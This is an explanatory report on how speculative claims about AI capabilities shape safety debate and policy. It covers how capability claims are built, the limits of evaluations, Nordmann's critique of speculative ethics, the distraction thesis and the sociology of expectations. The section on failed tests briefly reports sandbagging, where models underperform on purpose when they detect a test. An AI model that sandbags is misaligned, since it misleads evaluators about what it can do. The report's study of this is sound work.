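# How speculative claims about AI capabilities shape AI safety debate and policy

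## What a capability claim says, and how well it can be supported

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field concerns whether AI systems have particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, helping someone make a weapon, or carrying on a long project without supervision. Some of these abilities exist today, researchers expect others within a few years, and some appear only in thought experiments. Writers on AI risk often describe all of them in the present tense ("AI can..."), so lawmakers and journalists who repeat the sentence cannot tell whether the ability exists, is expected, or is hypothetical.

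A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given task under given conditions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions are the part people usually leave out when they repeat a claim.

The claims that matter most for safety concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. People learn what these models can do mainly through evaluations, systematic assessments of a model's performance or weaknesses. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score, so that people can compare models. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. They may reword the instructions, give the model tools, write extra software around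 it (known as scaffolding), train it further, or let it work for longer.

A claim about what an AI system can do becomes a claim about danger only as part of a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, by what means, and what must be true at each step. For example, to rob a bank by computer, an attacker has to get into the bank's network, reach the payment system, move the money and keep it. Evidence about an AI system usually bears on one or two steps of a threat model.

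### The parts of a claim

The claim "AI can hack banks", invented for this example, leaves out eight things a reader needs to judge it. The table adds them one at a time for Model K, which is also invented.

| Component | What the sentence now adds | What changes for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model K, March version | The claim no longer covers AI in general |
| Task | takes over a bank's office network | Nobody has moved any money |
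| Conditions | in a simulation without security staff, with the model's safety filters off | A real bank may be harder, and the public version may refuse |
| Reliability | in 4 of 10 attempts | Failure is the commoner outcome |
| Human help | after a person supplies a staff password | A person did the break-in |
| Comparison | a job of about 15 hours for a skilled human | The news may be speed and cost, since people could already do it |
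| Date | in March 2026 | Later models may do better |
| Source | according to the developer | The reader knows whose test it was |

Adding detail can make a claim milder or more alarming. If Model K had started without a password and succeeded in all 10 attempts against a guarded network, a full statement of the result would be much more alarming than "AI can hack banks", and more useful to a bank's security staff.

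In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identify many of the same parts by looking at test design. Their framework separates the task from the system being evaluated (its name, version and any further training) and from the operating context, which includes tools, settings and computing budget. It also includes success criteria and baselines.

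*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives an example of a full capability claim. The claim is clumsily worded, but each clause rules out a misreading. The institute estimates that in its own set-up, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's test set.

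Even a model's name can be too imprecise for a capability claim, because versions that perform differently can share it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the testers thought would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model), also called Mythos Preview, then finished it in 6 of 10.

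### Four ways of supporting a claim

The components specify what someone is claiming. This report uses "status" to mean how the claim is supported. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is acceptably safe. It separates the claim from the evidence and from the argument that connects the two. It also notes that discussions of AI safety often proceed before any harm has happened, with severity "inferred rather than observed". A capability claim can have one of four statuses.

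**Demonstrated** means that a named system has shown the ability in a reported test or in use. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly did so in 12 out of 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

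An **inferred** claim is a conclusion about an existing system drawn from indirect evidence, such as a proxy test. For example, a writer might conclude that a model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure because it scores well on written chemistry questions. The conclusion may be right, but nobody has observed the model doing this.

A capability is **projected** when someone expects a later system to have it, based on a stated trend, model or forecast. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A writer who extends that rate for a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gets tasks of about an hour and a half. That projection would be the writer's own, because the institute says its curve "is not a future prediction".

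A claim is **hypothetical** when someone supposes an ability for the sake of argument, without estimating whether or when it will exist. "Suppose that an AI system could persuade anyone of anything" is an example. So is much talk of artificial general intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues define as a "hypothetical" system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. But whether a claim is hypothetical depends on how its author makes it. A forecaster who gives a date for such a system, and a method for arriving at the date, has made a projection.

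Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark results are themselves inferences, because a score is evidence of ability only if you already have a theory of what being capable at the task means. If they are right, very little seems to have been demonstrated rather than inferred. The distinction still holds if a claim is limited to what happened on the test, such as "the model answered 90% of these questions correctly", whereas "the model understands chemistry" needs a theory. Even a modest claim can fail if the questions were in the training data, since the model may be repeating memorised answers.

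### Cases on the border

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which shows that it can complete the attack if "can" means that it sometimes does. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present in a model. A result like this one rules out absence but doesn't establish robust presence.

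How much the missing robustness matters depends on the threat model. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can retry freely will succeed at least once in five tries about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If the first failure would expose the attacker, the chance of success is only 30%. Ten attempts is also a small sample. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 7% to about 65%, and even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of around 74%.

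Results from a simplified copy of a real setting may not carry over to the real one. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network, but that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy, the December range, was more realistic because it had stronger security controls and its builders had not deliberately planted a route in. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The tests demonstrated a takeover of the simulated network, but the claim that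 a model could take over a guarded company is still an inference from that result, though the evidence for it is rather better than it was in April.

Tests can overstate or understate what an AI system can do in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* likewise warns that synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that tests can also understate capability. A real setting may allow approaches that the testers never thought of.

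Sometimes only the developer has seen an ability. Outsiders know little about models that companies use internally, and when a company holds a model back from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only those it gives access to, such as the AI Security Institute, can test it. If a company names the system, describes the test and gives the result, the claim is demonstrated, with the company as its source. If it only announces that its model can do something, outsiders have just the company's word and should treat the ability as inferred at most. Some results avoid this problem because anyone can check a computer-verified proof or a working piece of software.

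### What a failed test leaves open

Success on a test shows that a system can do at least that much. Failure is harder to interpret, because the test may be at fault. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type. Other researchers then put new scaffolding around the same model, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt each and 100% with several. The first result was therefore far below the limit of the model's ability.

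Elicitation also depends on how long a model is allowed to work. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 each on average, so an evaluator who saves money with a lower limit can miss capabilities that a serious attacker could easily afford to use. The finding covers cyber tasks and may not carry over to all software engineering.

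A model can also fail a test because of an obstacle unrelated to the capability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the institute declined to conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, but this does not show for certain what the April checkpoint could do. A model may also perform below its ability because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

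A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, and the evidence is stronger when the test was more likely to reveal that ability. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it 50% likely that a model has some ability. If the test had a 20% chance of revealing the ability in a model that has it, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate to 44%. If the test had a 95% chance, a failure lowers the estimate to about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, and that result carries some weight because two other models solved the range in every completed run, which shows that the test can reveal the ability.

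But evaluators seldom know the figure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance, so evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. They concede that the problem is smaller for misuse by people, because evaluators then need only find whatever an attacker could find. Evaluators might manage this for amateurs but probably not for a state. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that, because of the same gap, developers have a duty to publish their results as lower bounds and describe the elicitation behind them, so that others know what remains untested.

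Forecasting what future models will be able to do is harder still, and more testing of today's models does not remove the difficulty. Evaluators can question an existing model, change its tools and run it again, but for a future model they have only its predecessors and an assumption about how capabilities will develop from them. Many company safety policies rely on a weaker "precursor" ability showing up in tests early enough to warn of a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the two abilities might appear together, or so close together that the dangerous one arrives before the next scheduled test.

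### Status errors in both directions

A status error means giving a claim a stronger or weaker status than its evidence supports. Someone who wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview "can take over any company's network" was presenting a doubtful inference as a demonstrated ability. Someone who writes in December 2026 that AI "might one day" take over a simulated company network unaided makes the opposite error, because AI has already been shown to do this.

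The second kind often comes from omitting the system tested or the date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category, although the typical paper had tested models well behind the best ones then available. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be checked gave the date of the evaluation. In an invented but realistic example, a study tests the small model GPT-4o mini without tools or step-by-step reasoning, the abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, and they caution that a conclusion is not necessarily wrong because the models tested were behind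 the frontier. A better model might also fail at diagnosis, but testing GPT-4o mini cannot show whether it would.

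## From "if" to "then": the philosophical case against speculative ethics

Speculative ethics is ethical debate about technologies that do not exist yet and may never exist. In the 2000s philosophers argued over whether it was worth doing. Their main example was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, which enthusiasts expected to produce implants that read thoughts, material abundance and an end to ageing. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann argued that ethicists who debated such prospects were misleading people and wasting a scarce resource. Critics of talk about AI catastrophe have since made similar arguments.

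Nordmann criticizes what he calls the "if-and-then" statement, which begins with a technology that someone might develop and ends with a consequence that seems to demand attention now. Along the way the speaker drops the "if", which Nordmann calls "foreshortening the conditional". In the previous section's terms, this is a status error, because the speaker introduces the technology as hypothetical and then treats it as projected, or even demonstrated, without offering new evidence.

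### How the "if" drops out

Nordmann's clearest example concerns life extension. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. But he thinks this conditional gets shortened into an accusation: anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. He doesn't say who made the accusation, though he quotes the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between saving a life through medicine and saving it by defeating ageing. Written out in full, the reasoning looks like this:

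1. If people can stop ageing, they must ask whether withholding the treatment is murder.
2. People can stop ageing.
3. So they must ask whether withholding the treatment is murder.
4. So anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but nobody has established line 2, and the speaker usually leaves it unsaid. Line 4 would not follow even if line 2 were true, because asking a question does not settle it, and doubting that a treatment will work is different from withholding one that works.

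One of Nordmann's AI examples has the same form. He attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson, among others, the proposal that if machine intelligence leads to "ever greater machine agency", then we need to change our criminal codes to hold machines responsible. A defensible version would be that if machines came to understand what they were doing and to act on their own decisions, legislators would have to ask whether a machine could be guilty of a crime. This does not justify rewriting the criminal code today. Legislators would also need separate arguments that such machines are coming and that waiting for them to arrive would leave too little time, though both claims may be true.

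Some legal questions about AI don't depend on speculation about future capabilities. In 2026, models took over a simulated company network without human help. Such models already act with a good deal of independence, so it makes sense to ask now who is liable when a system like that does damage. Whether the system itself could be guilty still concerns a hypothetical machine.

### Reasons to believe the "if"

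Nordmann's first objection is that if-and-then reasoning depends on credulity. His premises are that such an argument supports its conclusion only if there is reason to believe the "if", and that the people who use such arguments don't supply one. He concludes that nobody should treat the result as serious foresight. The first premise is a matter of logic and hard to dispute. The second is about how particular people argue, so it has to be checked case by case.

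Some of Nordmann's cases are convincing. He cites a 2006 *Guardian* article predicting that in 30 years people would routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants, which it defended as the "most conservative" of a range of scenarios. But wilder predictions are no evidence for a milder one, and Nordmann complains that the journalist did not reach this assessment by consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

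Another case comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. They recorded that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", they added, patients might communicate at something like the speed of natural speech by 2020. A "similar rate" could mean that the speed rises by the same number of bits every year, which gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 22 letters. It could also mean that the speed multiplies by 20 every four years, which gives about 1.4 million bits a minute, roughly 200 times as fast as anyone talks. The forecast therefore requires a reason to expect a particular kind of growth, as well as the measurements. Nordmann adds that progress in spelling out words by effort of concentration, however fast the spelling gets,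 is not progress towards transmitting thoughts.

Nordmann is less convincing about AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption" that could well prove false, so it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring "equiprobability" from a lack of certainty, and of shifting the burden of proof as creationists do. Nordmann is right that failing to rule something out does not make it likely. But in the passage he quotes, Bostrom argues that people should not take the absence of such machines for granted, without claiming that the two futures are equally likely. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible" without offering evidence about AI research. AI models now break into simulated company networks unaided, so Bostrom's caution looks better justified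 than Nordmann's confidence.

Nordmann does not reject every statement about the future. In a footnote he considers the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if the climate keeps heating up as it has. This too has an "if" and an alarming consequence, but he says people did not respond by designing an ethics for life under water. The warning served as a backdrop to what he calls the "salient questions" of whether we have reason to believe the trends will continue and whether we can do something to stop them. Those questions concern the past and the present, so people can investigate them. Nordmann also points out that belief in global warming does not depend on assuming new capabilities or dramatic scientific breakthroughs.

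This gives a usable test for projections about AI, and some of them partly pass it. The AI Security Institute's doubling time for cyber tasks describes a measured trend, so anyone extending it can ask Nordmann's salient question and look for evidence about whether the trend will last. But a climate scientist can also appeal to a physical model in which, as Nordmann puts it, further warming is a natural consequence of conditions that humans have created. No comparable theory explains why AI abilities should keep doubling at a given rate. A projection from the cyber trend is therefore better supported than the 2020 forecast for brain implants but worse supported than one from a climate model. Nordmann accepts concern about warming even though most of its damage still lay ahead when he wrote, so he does not object to concern for the future as such.

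### Questions without a standpoint

His most philosophical objection is that questions about radically enhanced human beings are unintelligible. He argues that people need a standpoint to judge a future, and that every available one fails. They could measure the future against a fixed human nature, but judging by history, there is no such thing. They could measure it against life today, but the imagined future is one in which today's conditions no longer hold. They could decide for future people what is good for them, which is paternalistic, or decline to judge at all, which means giving up on ethics.

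Nordmann adds the premise that we cannot, "strictly speaking", imagine ourselves as something other than we are. So people who think they are imagining better humans are really picturing a person as a set of functions, such as memory, lifespan and speed, and asking whether each could be increased. They get stuck when asked to picture a better humanity as a whole. Nordmann wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating each other up.

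The objection has some force against talk of perfected humans, but it would also rule out questions that make sense. Engineers who bury nuclear waste make decisions for distant people whose values they cannot know, and we can still sensibly ask whether they do it well. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who replied to Nordmann in 2008, doubted that the problem exists. Most claims about dangerous AI abilities do not raise it. If criminals used an AI system to empty bank accounts next year, the victims would be people like us, and we could judge their losses by today's standards.

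AI debates have a milder form of this problem, in that people often disagree about what they are predicting. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complained in 2025 that discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unclear about what AGI is and when it will arrive, which makes its merits hard to contest. Such claims are vague rather than unintelligible, and a forecaster can fix them by saying what would count as AGI and by when they expect it.

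### Scarce attention

The objection with the longest afterlife is about waste. Nordmann writes that ethical concern is scarce and "must not be squandered on incredible futures", least of all when these distract from developments already under way. The argument needs three premises:

- People can give only so much attention to ethical questions.
- Attention that goes to remote technologies is lost to present ones.
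- Present technologies deserve the attention more.

Two years later, Nordmann and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology policy, made the point in terms of opportunity costs, the value of what people give up when they use a resource one way rather than another (*Mind the gap revisited*, 2009). While ethicists discussed the privacy of people whose implants could reveal their thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. Remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals, had also received little attention. These examples make neglect plausible, but the paper does not count publications or show that ethicists would have studied brain stimulation if they had not been busy with mind-reading.

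Nordmann and Rip also describe a problem unrelated to scarcity. When ethicists debate whether a promised device would be acceptable, they lend credibility to the promise. According to Nordmann and Rip, this is why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology are the first to call for ethical discussion of it. They propose a "reality check" before the ethical debate begins, in which ethicists, journalists and policymakers would discuss the "quality of promises", meaning which predictions are plausible enough to merit reflection and action. They note that few institutions have any incentive to do this, or to hold people to account for their claims.

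Roache's reply accepts that attention is limited but denies that present issues always deserve more of it. She argued that people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, and that the distinction between speculative and non-speculative questions distracts from that aim. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. An ethics confined to safely predictable developments would leave scientists without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work.

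Suppose a technology already in use has a 90% chance of injuring 1,000 people, while a remote one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring 10 million. The expected number of injuries is 900 for the first and 10,000 for the second, so if the same effort would prevent either, it should go to the remote technology. But if the remote chance is really 1 in 100,000, the expected number falls to 100, and the effort should go to the technology already in use. The ranking flips at about 1 in 11,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the chance is above or below that for a technology nobody has built. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) raises this difficulty about the language of risk in general. People commonly define risk as probability multiplied by impact, but for early technologies the probabilities may be "sheer unknowns".

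The philosopher Huw Price applied an argument like Roache's to AI in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He was answering *Nature*, which had told readers in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle is sound, but it covers only when people may not dismiss a risk, not how much of their time to spend on it.

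Nordmann and Rip argued that unnecessary preparation uses up effort that could have gone elsewhere, in answer to those who would rather raise an irrelevant concern than be caught unprepared. That is true, but Roache can include the lost effort in her calculation. The two sides then agree on the method but disagree about how likely a given technology is, how bad it would be, and how much early thought would help. Nordmann's general rule in favour of the present fails, but his demand for evidence still holds because the calculation can't be done without it.

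Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, replied differently in 2010. He thought the critics were right that applied ethics, which is supposed to guide decisions, cannot do so on the basis of mere speculation. He proposed calling the more speculative work "explorative philosophy" instead. Its practitioners would first examine what anyone knows about the imagined future, and would use the scenario to clarify concepts and find questions, but not to derive instructions. Diane Michelfelder made a related case in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), arguing from the history of environmental ethics that speculation can reveal values and questions people would otherwise miss.

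Grunwald is closer to Nordmann than he may seem. Nordmann accepts thought experiments, and says that philosophers take such scenarios "seriously enough to generate insights from them" without believing them. He is also willing to scrutinise the visions behind research that is already funded. AI Now reports that companies have made AGI central to their pitch to investors, so by that standard it is a proper subject for ethicists today, whether or not it is near.

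The remaining premise is that attention to remote technologies takes attention away from present ones. This is a claim about what people do, so philosophy cannot settle it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In the AI debate this premise has become the distraction thesis, which holds that talk of human extinction, or of AGI generally, draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. AI Now applies a version of it to government. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and says the prospect of it gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while present systems affect their citizens. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people are not set up to solve climate change anyway. AI Now takes such remarks to imply that society should build more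 data centres and let AGI solve the problem. It also argues that warnings of extinction help the industry by making its products seem all-powerful, and that they have narrowed policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

AI Now argued in part that AI systems were too flawed to deserve such fear, and the cyber results of 2026 have weakened that argument. The claim about attention does not depend on it, because a real danger can still take up more of a legislature's time than it should.

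The subtitle of Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". In an article about the paper from Georgia Tech, his university, Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, says that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of technology's effects on society and politics, because they concentrate on the mechanism and are overwhelmed by its success. He may be right, and his remark is a good reason to include other experts. But a computer scientist who is a poor judge of politics can still be right that a machine will be able to do something dangerous.

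*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) applies the thesis to another speculative debate, over whether robots could have rights. It argues that ethicists' investment in imagined artificial beings "systematically marginalizes" documented harms to people, often people already on the margins of society. The paper claims that the speculative debates are at least as prominent as work on algorithmic harm. If that is true, its complaint about priorities is fair, but showing that the debates displace this work would also require knowing what the same ethicists would have written about otherwise.

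Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the thesis on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

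The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P value indicates how likely chance alone is to produce an effect that large, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
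| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on ratings of those harms should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result shouldn't be dismissed, but Study 3 was more likely to detect such an effect. It had more participants, and each rated all the statements about each kind of outcome, whereas participants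 in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. Study 3 found a small difference in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The capability question asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe but probably won't has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the measure might mix up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions for these in the later studies. Still, we can't tell from the increases of 0.28 and 0.25 whether the headlines changed people's beliefs about what AI can do or about what it will do.

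Another message test supports the same conclusion about public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reports that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. It adds that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. The researchers want to mobilise the public and have an interest in finding messages that work, but this result would be surprising if fear of extinction were crowding out people's other concerns.

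None of this tests Nordmann's premise where it is most plausible, in institutions with limited time and money. A survey participant can raise every rating at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearing days, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of the thesis uses the ratings. The control group read no headlines, so comparisons with it also cannot show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about bias on a front page. Hoes stated the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction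 in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Evidence about those institutions is thinner. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from media sources and look for its supposed effects. They find that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also cite search trends and funding for AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown.

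These examples count against the strongest version of the thesis, that governments neglect present harms because they are preoccupied with extinction. They are little evidence against weaker versions. Interest in present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction, and a handful of American examples from before 2025 cannot show whether that happened. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Even so, Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their effort on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

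## How promises about a technology create obligations

Nordmann and Rip warned that ethicists who debate a promised device lend credibility to the promise. Rip had already studied the effects of such credibility as part of his work in the sociology of expectations. Sociologists in this field study how people use claims about the future in the present, and mostly leave it to others to judge whether those claims will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking "at" the future instead of "into" it.

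Suppose a company announces that AI will design most new medicines by 2035. A forecaster would estimate how likely that is, while a sociologist of expectations would study who is listening and what they do next. An investor might buy shares, a university might open a department, and a rival company might start a similar project to avoid being left behind. All of this can happen years before anyone knows whether the announcement was right.

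The word "promise" causes some confusion. In ordinary English a promise is a commitment, and someone who breaks it has done wrong. Sociologists of expectations often mean potential, as in "a promising field", so a promise can exist that nobody made. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, describes a Twitter exchange that went wrong for this reason. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, referred to geoengineering researcher David Keith's "promise" that deliberately cooling the planet would be cheap and technically easy. Keith wasn't sure what promise he was supposed to be making. He had made a capability claim, and his book followed it with a warning about the dangers.

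Promises about a technology create obligations when other people act on them. According to one of the field's founding articles, quoted by Nerlich, expectations attract allies, define roles and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

### Performative, self-fulfilling and false

Sociologists of expectations call promises performative, meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as saying "I bet you sixpence" to make a bet. The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie later applied it to economics. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that when traders adopted a formula for pricing options in the 1970s, market prices moved closer to what the formula predicted.

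The term has since become so broad that *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), a review of 3,532 works, warns that it could become a vague slogan. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, proposes three narrower meanings. A statement is generically performative if it has any effects at all. It is reflexively performative if it changes what it describes in a way that affects whether it is true. It is constitutively performative if making the statement is enough to make it true, as with the bet. A promise about AI is never constitutively performative, because nobody can create a technology by announcing it. Evidence that talk of AGI attracted investment shows that the talk had an effect. Showing that the talk helped bring AGI about would also require evidence that the money brought AGI closer.

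A self-fulfilling prophecy is something more specific, which the sociologist Robert Merton defined in 1948 as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) adds that the outcome must have been different if people had believed something else. He also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what happened and think the belief was correct from the start.

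Merton's example was a run on a bank, and variations on it show how these ideas differ. For example, a newspaper might predict that a bank will fail.

- The bank is sound, but frightened customers withdraw their money and it collapses. The prediction was self-fulfilling.
- The bank was hopelessly in debt and would have failed next month anyway. The prediction brings the failure forward, so it is performative, but it was also correct for reasons that had nothing to do with the newspaper.
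- The government reads the prediction and guarantees all deposits, and the bank survives. The prediction had a large effect and turned out to be false.

We cannot tell whether a prediction is true from its effect on people or money. This is the main limit of the approach, and readers easily forget it. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, observes that sociologists tend to hear MacKenzie's argument as a debunking of economics, although MacKenzie disavows that reading. *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), a critical blog post, points out that true theories change the world too, with many examples in the natural sciences. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where a company can exaggerate what its models will do, raise billions on the strength of it, and then use the money to build roughly what it described.

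### How membrane technology became a field

In *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), Rip and Harro van Lente set out step by step how promises about a technology create obligations. Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and block others. Engineers use them to remove salt from seawater, and hospitals use them to clean the blood of patients with kidney failure.

The process began with the umbrella term "membrane technology", which put separate lines of research under one name, so that a success in one could count in favour of the others. People outside the laboratories then began to listen to promises about the field as a whole. Once enough people were listening, others had to take a position. Even a firm that had never used a membrane needed a reason to ignore the technology, in case its competitors did not. The general promise then became an agenda of things that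 researchers ought to achieve, and funding and institutions followed. By then, people employed in membrane technology had to show results, so a term that began largely as a label now described a real field.

In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises are "converted into requirements". Moore's law is an example. It began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to keep up this pace has to plan for it too, or its products will be out of date on the day they go on sale. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes such a "law" as man-made but almost self-fulfilling, if people supply enough money and effort.

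According to the same essay, alternatives also tend to disappear in this process. When molecular biologists promoted genetically modified crops in the 1980s as an answer to world hunger, they presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Once research money goes to one option, the neglected ones fall further behind, and it becomes hard to find out whether they would have been better.

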